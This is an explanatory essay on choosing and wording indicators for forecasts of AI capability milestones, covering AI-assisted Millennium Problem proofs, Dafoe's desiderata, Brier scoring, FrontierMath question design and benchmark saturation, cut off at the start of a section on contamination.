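# Choosing indicators for forecasts of AI capability milestones: benchmarks, expert judgment, and publications or announcements

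## What an indicator has to do

AI capability forecasting means estimating when AI systems will first reach a *capability milestone*, which is something they cannot yet do. Survey researchers, forecasting platforms and prediction markets collect these estimates, and people who plan AI policy or safety research use them. Milestones are usually described too loosely to check directly, so whoever sets the question picks an *indicator*, an observable event or number that stands in for the milestone. A *forecasting question* combines the indicator with a date and *resolution criteria*, the written rules for deciding the answer. A *resolver* (a person, panel, platform or program) applies those rules, and the decision is the question's *resolution*.

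How accurately people can forecast an indicator is separate from how closely the indicator tracks the milestone, so a forecaster with an excellent record on indicators may still know little about when the milestones will arrive.

### One milestone and its stand-ins

On most readings, AI systems have now reached the milestone of original research in mathematics, but the date they reached it is still open to argument. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof by an internal AI system that solutions to the equations of fluid motion can develop a singularity in finite time. This was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with the company's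 model Claude. Both proofs came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

Suppose a forecaster said in 2020 that AI had a 30% chance of doing original mathematical research by the end of 2026. Scoring that forecast requires a yes or a no, but readers can agree on the facts and still disagree on the answer. One reader says no, or not quite, because AI's role in the Riemann proof sounds like that of a very strong assistant. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Another reader says yes, and that it happened well before September, because AI systems had already solved several open problems posed by Paul Erdős. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* found those results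 hard to interpret, since it was unclear how significant the problems were or how hard people had tried to solve them. A more demanding reader thinks research is unfinished until mathematicians understand the result. Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) leans this way, calling the Riemann announcement historic but expecting an arduous journey from there to "the required state of rigorous human understanding".

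An indicator settles by stipulation whether a milestone has been reached, and there are several to choose from. Epoch AI keeps a benchmark of unsolved mathematical problems, so a forecasting question could depend on how many of them AI systems solve. It could also depend on the verdict of a panel of mathematicians, a survey of mathematicians, a publication, a company's announcement or a prize.

The choice of indicator can determine whether and when a question resolves as yes. Anyone using a company's announcement of a solved Millennium problem would have resolved the question as yes on 8 September. *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), on the forecasting platform Metaculus, instead requires an AI system "operating independently" and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal. Alpöge's proof met neither condition when he released it, because he had steered the work and released roughly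 17 million lines of code with no paper. Using the prize as the indicator would take longer still. Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* (2018), the institute will not consider a solution until a qualifying outlet has published it, at least two years have passed since publication, and mathematicians around the world generally accept it. The reference site MathWorld has split its table to show mathematical status and the institute's own status in separate columns. In late November, its *Millennium Prize Problems* listed the Riemann hypothesis as "solved" in the first column and "active" in the second.

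How a question treats human-AI collaboration can change the forecast just as much. In the market *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, traders at one point put 3% on "AI Model" and 20% on "Human-AI Collaboration". The forecast for AI doing mathematics therefore differs about sevenfold depending on which of those outcomes counts. Epoch AI had the same difficulty with its benchmark. Until September 2026, it marked a problem as solved by AI only if the system had worked completely autonomously, and credited every other solution to humans. Then several problems were solved by people who were actively directing an AI and probably would not have succeeded without it. On 16 September the group added a third label, "human + AI".

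### Three roles for experts

Experts appear all over this subject, and readers easily lose track of what they are there to do.

Experts sometimes make forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) describes LEAP, a recurring survey of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially assist in solving one, by 2040. That prediction has no bearing on how the question resolves.

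Experts sometimes judge whether a milestone has been reached. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, used a second set of experts to define the vague phrase "substantially assist". As its *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains, the AI's help counts if five mathematicians who specialise in the field of the solved problem would agree that the AI-assisted part is original, important and probably impossible without the AI. These mathematicians resolve the question by looking at a finished proof, and they don't need to forecast anything.

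Sometimes the indicator is expert opinion itself, and a forecaster has to predict what other people will think. A question might read, "What share of the panel will say in 2030 that AI does original research in mathematics?" The answers are easy to misread. Suppose one panellist is sure that 30% of the panel will say yes, while another thinks there is a 30% chance that nearly everyone will say yes and a 70% chance that nearly everyone will say no. Both may write down "30%", but only the second means anything like a 30% probability that AI will be doing such research. According to comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its report after critics pointed out an error over a question framed in this way.

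### Dafoe's six desiderata

Later writers keep returning to a checklist for choosing indicators in an appendix to *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), a research agenda from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The appendix calls indicators "forecasting targets" and lists six properties they should have.

Indicators should be *relevant*, meaning that they bear on something of economic, security or technical importance. They should also be *accurate*, which Dafoe defines with two probabilities. Let E be the occurrence, or near occurrence, of the important event, and let Y be the indicator reaching its target. Then P(Y|E) and P(not Y|not E) should both be close to 1. In other words, the indicator should almost certainly reach its target if the event has occurred or nearly occurred, and almost certainly not reach it otherwise. Medical testers call the first probability *sensitivity* and the second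 *specificity*.

Dafoe mentions two ways an indicator can become less accurate. People may game it, reaching Y by a route that does not require E to be near. Or Y may depend on something irrelevant, such as whether a target acquires symbolic importance for researchers. The Navier–Stokes proof illustrates the second. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, OpenAI took up the Millennium problems after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of them. It started on 1 September and ran about 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours, probably at a cost of millions of dollars. An equally hard but less famous problem might have gone unsolved for longer. The date of the proof therefore reflects both what OpenAI's system could do and what the company chose to spend money on at the time.

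Third, a target should be *well specified*: unambiguous and publicly observable, so that nobody asks later what the question meant. Dafoe cites a test from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which a question is ready only if a clairvoyant who can see the future perfectly could answer it without asking for clarification. Dafoe writes that it should be uncontroversial whether E has taken place, but by his own definitions he must mean Y, an easy slip to make. Good drafting can make Y uncontroversial but not E, since people may go on arguing about whether AI "really" does research long after every question on the subject has resolved.

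Targets should also be *near-term probable*. If every event on a list has less than a 1% chance of happening, a forecaster learns almost nothing when none of them happens. A yes-or-no question with a 50% chance of resolving yes yields one bit of information on average, compared with about 0.72 bits at 20% and only about 0.14 at 2%. Dafoe still considers a long shot worth asking about if someone disagrees with the consensus and gives it a middling probability, because a surprise would then be very informative.

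Fifth, targets should be *epistemically temporally fractal*, which means that doing well on the short-range questions should be a sign of doing well on the long-range ones. Dafoe expects this where the same causes will keep operating over the long term. This is a reasonable hope, but it is hard to confirm until the long-range questions resolve.

Last, a set of targets should be *jointly maximally informative*. "AI proves the Riemann hypothesis" and "AI solves a Millennium problem" make a poor pair because the first entails the second. A question about whether mathematicians take up conjectures proposed by AI systems would add more, because it covers a different route to the same milestone.

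Relevance and accuracy concern the link between an indicator and the milestone. Near-term probability and the fractal property have more to do with finding out who forecasts well, and a question can be excellent for that purpose even if it provides almost no information about the milestone.

The list is also hard to satisfy. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, call the desiderata useful guidelines and add that creating such targets in practice "remains very difficult". They had asked a small group of experts to rate methods for forecasting AI on a scale from 1 to 5. "Identifying clear and effective forecasting targets" scored above the average for all methods on importance (4.29 against 3.64) and below it on feasibility (3.67 against 3.88). Only six or seven people rated that item, so the decimals mean little, but people who have tried to write such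 questions will recognize the pattern.

### How questions go wrong

Terraform (a forum name) and Goldhaber's series of posts, *AI Forecasting Infrastructure*, includes a database of 76 questions about AI progress. It also catalogues the ways in which such questions, including many of their own, fail.

The most familiar failure is *ambiguity*, where a key term has several meanings. "AGI" is one example, and "operating independently" in the Metaculus question is another. According to Smithsonian Magazine, OpenAI's agents worked on Navier–Stokes largely autonomously. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) stresses instead that OpenAI's own paper acknowledges mathematicians and AI models working together. Forecasters who disagree about whether the system was operating independently are forecasting different events. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster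 (someone with a top record in earlier, mostly geopolitical, forecasting tournaments), warned in an interview with the Forecasting Research Institute that with a badly defined question "you might get 100 people forecasting 100 different questions".

A question is *underspecified* when its wording is clear but its rules don't cover something that could easily happen. Suppose a question resolves as yes if a reputable journal article finds that commercial speech recognition makes fewer errors than human transcribers. If an article then finds that this is true for recordings of HR meetings but false nearly everywhere else, the resolver has to make up a rule. A current example from prize markets is Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?* Its rules require a positive proof of the problem as originally stated and exclude counterexamples. But the official statement of the Navier–Stokes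 problem accepts a proof either that solutions stay smooth or that they break down, and OpenAI proved breakdown, so a trader could reasonably defend either resolution.

A *spurious resolution* occurs when an event satisfies the letter of the question but has nothing to do with its purpose. For example, "Will a government have nationalised an AI lab by 2024?" would technically resolve yes if the United States took over General Motors to rescue its car factories and the company also owned a research division for self-driving cars.

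*Trivial pathways* are subtler, and probably more common. Terraform and Goldhaber considered asking when an AI would play the video game Angry Birds better than any human without hardcoded knowledge. They wanted to track progress on the things that make the game hard, such as reasoning about physics. They then noticed that hardly anybody was entering the annual Angry Birds competition, and that performance in it was even declining. The answer therefore depended almost entirely on whether a competent, funded team would bother to try. Prestige, Dafoe's irrelevant factor, again affected the question, but in the opposite direction from Navier–Stokes, because the competition had too little of it.

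A badly set threshold can spoil a question even when the idea behind it is sound. The date when AI will be able to do 100% of jobs may depend on a few unusual occupations (the example in the posts is "underwater basket weaving"). The date for 99.999% of jobs could be very different, for uninteresting reasons.

The last failure on the list is a question that rewards false reports. If the question is "Will the world end in 2024?", forecasters do best to enter the lowest probability the platform permits, whatever they believe, because if the world does end, nobody will be left to be rewarded for a higher one.

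More careful drafting deals with ambiguity and most underspecification. It helps much less with trivial pathways, where the wording may be flawless and the problem is what causes the event. For one of their own questions, Terraform and Goldhaber resorted to either/or criteria with a council of experts as a backup, and they conceded that the question could still fail if developers tuned their systems to the test.

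### Scoring the forecast

The end-of-the-world question is an extreme case of a general worry that forecasters may not report what they believe. Whether they do depends on how they are scored, which is usually with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, the score is (p − o)², where p is the probability the forecaster reports and o is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely confident mistake scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

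Suppose a forecaster privately believes that the chance of yes is q. The score to expect from reporting p is then

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The forecaster cannot change the term q(1 − q), which reflects how uncertain the event is. The other term is smallest, at zero, when p = q, so forecasters get the lowest expected score by reporting what they believe. A scoring rule with this feature is called *proper*. For a forecaster whose true belief is 30%, reporting 30% gives an expected score of 0.21, compared with 0.30 for reporting 0% and 0.25 for reporting 50%.

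Some reasonable-looking rules lack this feature. If the penalty were the distance between the forecast p and the outcome o, the same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.42 from an honest 30% but only 0.30 from a flat 0%, and so would do best to exaggerate. The Brier score also fails when one of the outcomes never gets scored. For example, a forecast of whether the world will end can be scored only if it doesn't. The expected penalty is then (1 − q)p², which is smallest at p = 0 whatever q is.

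A proper scoring rule rewards honest forecasts of the indicator, which can be far from the milestone, as LEAP's Millennium question shows. The question has three dates, 2027, 2030 and 2040. Mayland checked the resolution criteria and found that "solved" meant recognised by the Clay Mathematics Institute. Under the two-year rule, someone would have had to publish a solution before the end of 2025 for the 2027 question to resolve as yes. He gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. If the first question resolves as no, his score on it will be 0.0004, which is close to perfect. Someone who foresaw in 2025 exactly what AI would do to the Riemann hypothesis a year later, but overlooked the two-year rule and answered 90%, would score 0.81. Both scores would be fair, since the question was about recognition and Mayland had checked the criteria, but they wouldn't show who better understood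 the progress of AI in mathematics.

### From the indicator back to the milestone

Getting from Y back to E takes a different calculation, and sensitivity and specificity are what go into it. Start with a 30% belief that AI will have reached some milestone by a given date, and compare two indicators. The loose one, perhaps a company's announcement, has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.6. The strict one, perhaps a demanding review by outside experts, has 0.75 and 0.9. (The figures are invented for the illustration.)

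If the milestone has arrived in 300 of 1,000 possible futures, the loose indicator fires in 270 of those 300. It also fires in 280 of the other 700, because a specificity of 0.6 means false alarms in 40% of them. So it fires 550 times and is right in 270, or 49%. The strict indicator fires in 225 of the 300 and 70 of the 700, so it is right in 225 of the 295 futures where it fires, or 76%.

| | Loose indicator | Strict indicator |
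|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, P(Y given E) | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Specificity, P(not Y given not E) | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Belief in the milestone beforehand | 30% | 30% |
| Belief if the indicator fires | 49% | 76% |
| Belief if it does not fire | 7% | 11% |

The loose indicator catches nearly every real arrival, but only about half of its alarms are correct. False alarms also occur in mathematics. Scientific American's *No, AI Didn't Just Solve the Thorniest Problem in Math* covered one before Alpöge's proof appeared. A team at Anthropic had asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, and the model had quickly given up and turned to a similar-sounding question.

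If the loose indicator does not fire, belief that the milestone has been reached drops to 7%, because such a sensitive indicator would probably have fired if it had been. If the strict one does not fire, belief drops only to 11%. Someone who mainly wants reassurance that a dangerous capability has not arrived might therefore prefer the loose indicator, despite its false alarms. For most other purposes the strict one is better, and the Brier score can show by how much. At a 30% belief, the expected score for the milestone is 0.21. Knowing the loose indicator's result lowers that to about 0.165, and knowing the strict one's result lowers it to about 0.12, so the strict indicator removes roughly twice as much of the uncertainty.

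Both results depend heavily on how likely the milestone seemed beforehand. If it had seemed only 5% likely, even the strict indicator would raise belief to no more than 28% when it fired. Establishing that a less likely milestone has been reached takes higher specificity, so an indicator that is good enough for a likely milestone may be inadequate for an unlikely one.

Sensitivity also depends on the deadline, which question-writers tend to forget. An award from the Clay Mathematics Institute is probably about as specific as any indicator in mathematics. But a proof that appeared in 2026 has no chance of an award by the end of 2027. There will be no award by then whether or not AI has reached the milestone, so a reader who started at 30% should stay there. An award by 2030 is possible, but the only precedent took longer. Grigori Perelman posted a proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and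 2003, and the institute announced the prize in 2010. Suppose the sensitivity by 2030 is 0.4, which may be generous, and the specificity is 0.99. An award would then raise a 30% belief to 94%, while the absence of one would lower it only to 21%.

The question-writer has to guess such numbers from whatever cases seem comparable, because a milestone is first achieved only once, which leaves no past cases from which to count hits and false alarms. A rough guess is still enough to identify a flawed question like LEAP's for 2027, whose answer was almost settled before any mathematics had been done.

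## Writing a question on a benchmark score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. It is a convenient indicator because the score is public, usually appears soon after the model does, and doesn't require recruiting judges. A script can check a numerical answer in seconds, but full proofs may need expert reviewers. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI systems on research mathematics, brought thirty of them to Carnegie Mellon for two days in October to grade five systems' proofs for ten problems.

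Benchmarks also have a history, so a forecaster can extrapolate from earlier scores. The total number of problems is known too. By contrast, Adamczewski and Bloom complain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the solved problems AI companies announce are "a numerator without a denominator", because outsiders don't know how many others the systems failed on.

A benchmark's name doesn't pick out a single score. EconoTimes (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 in one test and 99.9% in another. The scores differed because the tests used different *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to a test. A question about "the score on ARC-AGI-3" could therefore resolve either way even if everyone agreed on the facts. To prevent that, the question-writer has to specify the benchmark and its version, the subset of problems, the threshold, who runs the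 test, which tools and how many attempts to allow, the spending limit, how to treat contamination (test questions or answers in a model's training data), which leaderboard counts, and what happens if the benchmark changes or disappears.

### FrontierMath and its owner

FrontierMath has probably been the subject of more carefully argued questions than any other mathematics benchmark. Epoch AI built it with more than 60 mathematicians and released it in November 2024, when the best models solved under 2% of it. Its problems are new and have known answers, unlike those in Epoch's collection of unsolved problems. Each answer is an integer or another object that a computer can compare exactly, such as a matrix. The model submits a short Python program that returns its answer, and a script checks the answer. Reviewers make sure that a guess has less than a 1% chance of being right. *Calabi-Yau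 at 50* (2026), which includes a contributor's memories of writing problems for the hardest tier, describes the required answer as a single exact number of about 20 digits and says this requirement made a benchmark of this size possible.

A drawback of automatic grading is that the score doesn't reflect the reasoning behind an answer. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes a problem that GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to solve. The model got credit even though it seems to have found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work.

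The original problems fall into three tiers. As Tetlock and Karger describe them, Tier 1 (a quarter of the problems) is at the level of a strong undergraduate or an olympiad, Tier 2 (half) needs serious graduate-level background, and Tier 3 (a quarter) needs a specialist. In July 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, with 50 research-level problems. After a revision in June 2026, the whole set has 338 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, and all but twelve are private.

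OpenAI has access to most of FrontierMath's private problems and their solutions. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned the 300 core problems and owns them. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose this, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know about it. When GPT-5.4 came out, OpenAI had the statements of all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them, plus 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems with solutions. Epoch AI held back the rest. Because OpenAI's models regularly set the record on FrontierMath, anyone writing a question on the benchmark has to decide whether this access matters.

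### Three wordings compared

LEAP asked its experts a question about FrontierMath in its first survey. AI Digest, which runs yearly forecasting surveys on AI, had already written another, *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, which appeared on Metaculus and on Manifold, a prediction market that runs largely on play money. A Manifold user wrote a third, *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2027?* The rules of the three questions differ in nearly every respect, although the questions sound interchangeable.

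| | LEAP | AI Digest, 2025 | Manifold, over 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of answer | Percentage, on three dates | Percentage (in ranges on Manifold) | Yes or no |
| Problems | Tiers 1–3 as of April 2025 | Original benchmark | Original benchmark |
| Whose test counts | Epoch AI's | Any that meets the rules | Any credible report |
| Best of many attempts | Not mentioned | Barred | Not mentioned |
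| Spending limit | Not mentioned | What human solvers would cost in wages | None |
| Contamination | Adjust or disqualify | Adjust or disqualify | Creator's discretion |

### Version and subset

The Manifold user promised in December 2024 to count only the "original" benchmark, regardless of what Epoch AI might add. A trader in a companion market, Manifold's *Will an AI achieve >80% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2027?*, still had to ask whether Tier 4 was included. The clarification that it wasn't came in February 2026. LEAP avoided this ambiguity by naming the tiers in the question.

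The choice of subset also determines what a high score means. Tiers 1 and 2 make up three quarters of the original problems, so a system could reach 75% without solving any that need a specialist. Another trader in the same market called the benchmark "boring" after learning how few of its problems were at the frontier. If the milestone is research-level mathematics, Tier 3 or Tier 4 alone is a better indicator, but its score is noisier because it has fewer problems.

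### Where to put the threshold

Question-writers often use round numbers, and forecasters tend to read equal steps between them as equal amounts of progress. A better scale is the *log-odds* of the score. For a score s, written as a fraction, the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, s/(1 − s).

The reason for using it comes from a simple model of testing. Suppose that all the problems are equally hard, with difficulty d, and that a system of ability a solves each with probability 1/(1 + e^−(a − d)). The expected score is then that same probability, and a little algebra gives

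ln(s/(1 − s)) = a − d.

A given gain in ability therefore adds the same amount to the log-odds whatever the system's starting score, but the gain in percentage points depends heavily on that score.

| Score | Gain in points | Odds multiplied by | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 2 | 2.04 | 0.71 |
| 10% to 20% | 10 | 2.25 | 0.81 |
| 45% to 55% | 10 | 1.49 | 0.40 |
| 90% to 95% | 5 | 2.11 | 0.75 |

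In log-odds, going from 2% to 4% is nearly as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, and about twice as big as going from 45% to 55%. Real benchmarks mix easy and hard problems, so the scale is only approximate, but it is useful for spotting a common mistake. Early in 2026 a trader in the 85% market argued that getting from 40% to 85% "requires a qualitative breakthrough, not just scaling". That step is 2.1 in log-odds, smaller than the 3.5 that models had already gained in going from 2% to 40%. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 98% on the harder Tier 4.

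Near the top of the range, errors in the benchmark matter more than the scale does. When FrontierMath launched, Epoch AI estimated that about 1 in 20 of its problems had an error. If a system can't score on those problems, it must solve 89% of the sound ones to score 85% overall, and no system can reach a threshold of 96%. Forecasters considered such errors on Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?*, which resolved as no. One of the listed reasons for doubt was that the "error rate is probably 10%".

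Chance also affects scores, especially on small problem sets. Tier 4 now has 41 private problems, so each is worth 2.4 points, and a system that can solve half of all such problems will score more than about 8 points above or below 50% roughly one time in three. Most questions use the best score from any model, which favors lucky runs. That is reason enough to set a threshold well above the current record.

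Asking for the score itself avoids choosing a threshold, unless the platform needs ranges. The top range in Manifold's 2025 market was 30% to 100%, and it ended up with 89% of the probability, so the market didn't show where in that range forecasters expected the score to fall. Manifold had to open a second market under the same title with narrower ranges.

### Who runs the test

Traders in that second market also disagreed about whose numbers to trust. OpenAI had reported 32% for its model o3-mini, using its own harness, and one trader objected that this was more than double what Epoch AI had measured. The trader argued that if somebody takes a school exam with unlimited time, internet access and ten tries, the result shouldn't be compared with other people's. Another replied that OpenAI hadn't cheated, and that what matters in practice is the whole system, including any software that makes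 the model work better.

They were really disagreeing about the milestone. The developer's score is relevant to someone who wants to know when AI will be able to do something by whatever means, but comparing this year's models with last year's requires one tester who treats them all alike. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that the scores might differ because OpenAI used a better harness, used more computing power, or tested on an earlier set of 180 problems rather than the later 290.

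Independent tests can go wrong too. When Epoch AI ran xAI's Grok 4 on Tier 4 in July 2025, server errors affected 8 of the 48 problems, and Epoch's scoring rules for that run counted most such failures as wrong answers. The recorded score was 2%. A question should allow a corrected rerun to replace a result like that.

### Tools, attempts and money

Rules on tool use vary, so naming the permitted tools in the question saves people from guessing. Epoch AI's standard test lets a model write and run Python. In its manual runs of *FrontierMath Tier 4*, Epoch AI also let models search the web, which it considers fair because the problems aren't online and mathematicians look things up. AI Digest's rules bar AI systems from using the internet if the humans they are compared with don't have access to it. One Metaculus user gave "tool use is not allowed" as a reason to expect a low score.

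Allowing repeated attempts can raise a score substantially. If a system has a 20% chance of solving a problem on each independent try, the chance that at least one of ten tries succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Testers write *pass@k* for the share of problems solved at least once in k tries. On Tier 4, GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of problems in one run and 17% at least once in two runs.

AI Digest bars pass@k because a mathematician has to submit one answer. A Manifold trader countered that nobody can guess FrontierMath answers, so unlimited retries "isn't a total cheat". That is fair if the question is whether a system can produce the right answer at all. But pass@k relies on an answer key to identify the correct attempt, and someone with a real problem and ten different answers doesn't have one. Majority voting, where the system tries many times and submits its most common answer, needs no key, and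 AI Digest's side was inclined to allow it if the cost stayed within bounds.

Those bounds are hard to set. Epoch AI cuts a model off at a million tokens (the units in which models read and write text) per problem. It raised its limit tenfold in November 2025, seven weeks before the year-end questions closed. Google's AI co-mathematician had no such limit when Epoch AI tested it on Tier 4, and *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that the system solved 23 of 48 problems, a record at the time. In First Proof's October results, GPT-6 Astra alone solved 7 of 10 problems for $36, and a harness built around the same model solved 9 for $1,888.

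AI Digest's limit, the wages that people would need for the same work, is sensible but proved very hard to apply. OpenAI had reported about 25% for its model o3 without disclosing the cost, and a trader asked how the question would resolve if it closed at the end of 2024. AI Digest's side guessed that o3 had cost $20 a problem to reach 8% and $10,000 a problem to reach 25%, compared with $200 and $1,000 for people. On a logarithmic scale the two cost lines cross at about 16%, which would have been the answer. They then decided they had probably misread a remark about o3's costs, cut its figures to $7 and $1,200, and got 24%. Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, the version for 2026, sets out the calculation in steps and names Eli Lifland, an AI forecaster, as final judge. It still depends on somebody estimating what people would need to be paid to solve each problem,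 whereas a limit in dollars is cruder but can be checked by anyone.

### Contamination, leaderboards and changes

LEAP and AI Digest both allow the resolver to adjust or disqualify a score if contamination has raised it substantially. Neither gives a method, and the evidence may not be clear enough for one. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of those that Epoch AI had held back. On Tier 4, it did better on the held-back problems, solving 55% of them against 25% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant, and with so few held-back problems, a moderate leak would be hard to tell from chance. The safest rule is to score only the held-back problems and accept the noise.

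The question also needs to name the source of the final number, because two sources that both look official can lead to a dispute when they differ. Traders in Manifold's second 2025 market asked whether Epoch AI's leaderboard would settle it. The rules named AI Digest, but one trader pointed out that AI Digest didn't seem to be updating its scores regularly.

Finally, the benchmark may change while the question is open. Epoch AI's June 2026 revision corrected or removed about two fifths of the problems, and the questions then open had very different provisions for it. LEAP would commission a test on the problems as they stood in April 2025, which keeps the forecast comparable but retains the errors. AI Digest's 2026 question moves to the new version if it is of "comparable difficulty", which someone will have to judge. The Manifold markets that promised to use the original have no rule for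 corrections on this scale. Metaculus annulled the Tier 4 part of *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks*, which ran until September 2026, probably because of the revision, and resolved the other three parts.

### A specimen question

Scores on Tier 4 have reached 98%, so it is no use for a new question. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) offers a replacement with plenty of room for scores to rise. The benchmark consists of 68 unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom picked for their significance and difficulty. A system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean. In the first results, published in September, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, while four other models solved none.

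**Will an AI system score at least 15% on FrontierMath Erdős by 30 June 2027?**

| Clause | Reason |
|---|---|
| **Version.** The benchmark is the list of 68 problems published on 1 September 2026, including later corrections to their Lean statements. | AI wrote 18 of the Lean statements, and Epoch AI warns of possible errors. Proving a misstated problem shouldn't count. |
| **Subset.** All 68 problems count, except those excluded for contamination. | Nobody can choose a favourable selection afterwards. |
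| **Threshold.** The system must solve at least 15% of the problems that count, which is 11 if all 68 do. | Astra solved only five even with extra attempts and larger budgets, so luck or cheaper computing alone is unlikely to be enough. From two problems to 11, the odds rise about sixfold. |
| **Tester.** Epoch AI runs the test, or someone else does so with its unmodified public code and publishes the logs. | A developer's private harness can't decide the result, and the question doesn't depend on one organisation. |
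| **Tools and attempts.** The system uses the standard tools, without internet access, and gets one attempt per problem. Only its first complete run counts, but problems that hit server errors may be rerun. | Extra attempts raised Astra's total from two to five. The exception covers cases like Grok 4's. |
| **Spending.** Each attempt may cost up to $300 at list prices and take up to 72 hours. | These are Epoch AI's own limits, and nobody has to estimate a mathematician's wages. |
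| **Contamination.** A problem doesn't count for a model if a solution was public before its training data ended, or before its release if the developer gives no date. | The resolver applies a date instead of judging how much a leak helped. |
| **Leaderboard.** Epoch AI's results page on 31 July 2027 decides, for models released by 30 June. If it omits a qualifying outside run, a judge named in advance checks the logs. | Testing takes time, and a fixed date removes the discretion that AI Digest allows over late results. |
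| **Changes.** If the protocol changes, only runs under the old one count. If no qualifying run of a model released in 2027 appears, the question is annulled. | Otherwise the question could resolve as no just because Epoch AI had stopped testing. |

The contamination clause tends to make the benchmark harder over time, because the problems solved first, and therefore excluded, are usually the easier ones. A later model may then score lower than an earlier one of equal ability. The short deadline reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it.

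A no would also be weaker evidence than a yes, because writing a proof in Lean can be much more work than finding it. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, on unit distances, the proof was 18 pages long and the later Lean version was 1.2 million lines. A system could be able to solve 11 of these problems and still exhaust its budget while formalising them.

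## How a benchmark can stop measuring the milestone before the forecast ends

The specimen question closes in less than seven months, partly because benchmarks go out of date quickly. Many questions about AI run for five or ten years. In that time, scores can reach the maximum, answers can leak, the owner can find mistakes and issue a new version, or people can stop running the test. The question may still resolve without dispute, even though the score barely measures the milestone by then.

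### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when scores are so high that it no longer distinguishes between systems. GPT-6 Astra has come within two points of the top on FrontierMath's Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3, and OpenAI also reported 100% for it on ExploitBench. A later model can hardly improve on these scores, even if it is much more capable. Tier 4 was fourteen months old when Astra came out. Saturation doesn't affect a forecast question whose threshold is well below the top score, but it makes a question useless for tracking a harder milestone, because capability keeps improving after the score stops rising.

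Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured how common this is among 60 text-based benchmarks. They call a benchmark "saturated" if the best models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score anyone can reach. If those scores are similar but well below that limit, say around 40%, they call the benchmark "stagnated", since a new kind of model might still score much higher.

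Their index is based on the gap between the best score and the fifth best. Dividing the gap by its standard error gives R, and the index is e^(−R²). The index is 1 when there is no gap and about 0.02 when the gap is two standard errors. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or higher, which means a gap of less than 0.6 standard errors.

Some readers will reasonably hesitate to rely on the figure of 29 because it depends on an unusual choice.

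To keep a few enormous tests from dominating the results, Akhtar and colleagues computed the standard error as if a test with n questions had only √n. Suppose the best model scores 90% on a 400-question test and the fifth best scores 80%. By the ordinary formula, the standard error is 2.5 points, a quarter of the gap, and the saturation index is practically zero. With √400 = 20 questions, the standard error is 11 points and the index is 0.45, which they class as moderate saturation. When they tried the ordinary formula, the ranking of the benchmarks barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band out of five. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the claim that about half of all benchmarks are saturated. The index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so it can't distinguish saturation from stagnation.

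Age and size were the best predictors of saturation. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, though this trend was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with more questions were less likely to be saturated. Keeping the questions private made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a benefit.

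A forecaster can tell that a benchmark is nearing saturation when the top scores are close to the maximum and the gap between the leading models is smaller than their error bars. Akhtar and colleagues recommend larger tests, regular refreshes and retirement rules set in advance. Question-writers can set a similar rule by naming a harder benchmark, with its own threshold, that the question will move to if, for example, three developers' models pass 90% on the first one.

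### Contamination and training to the test

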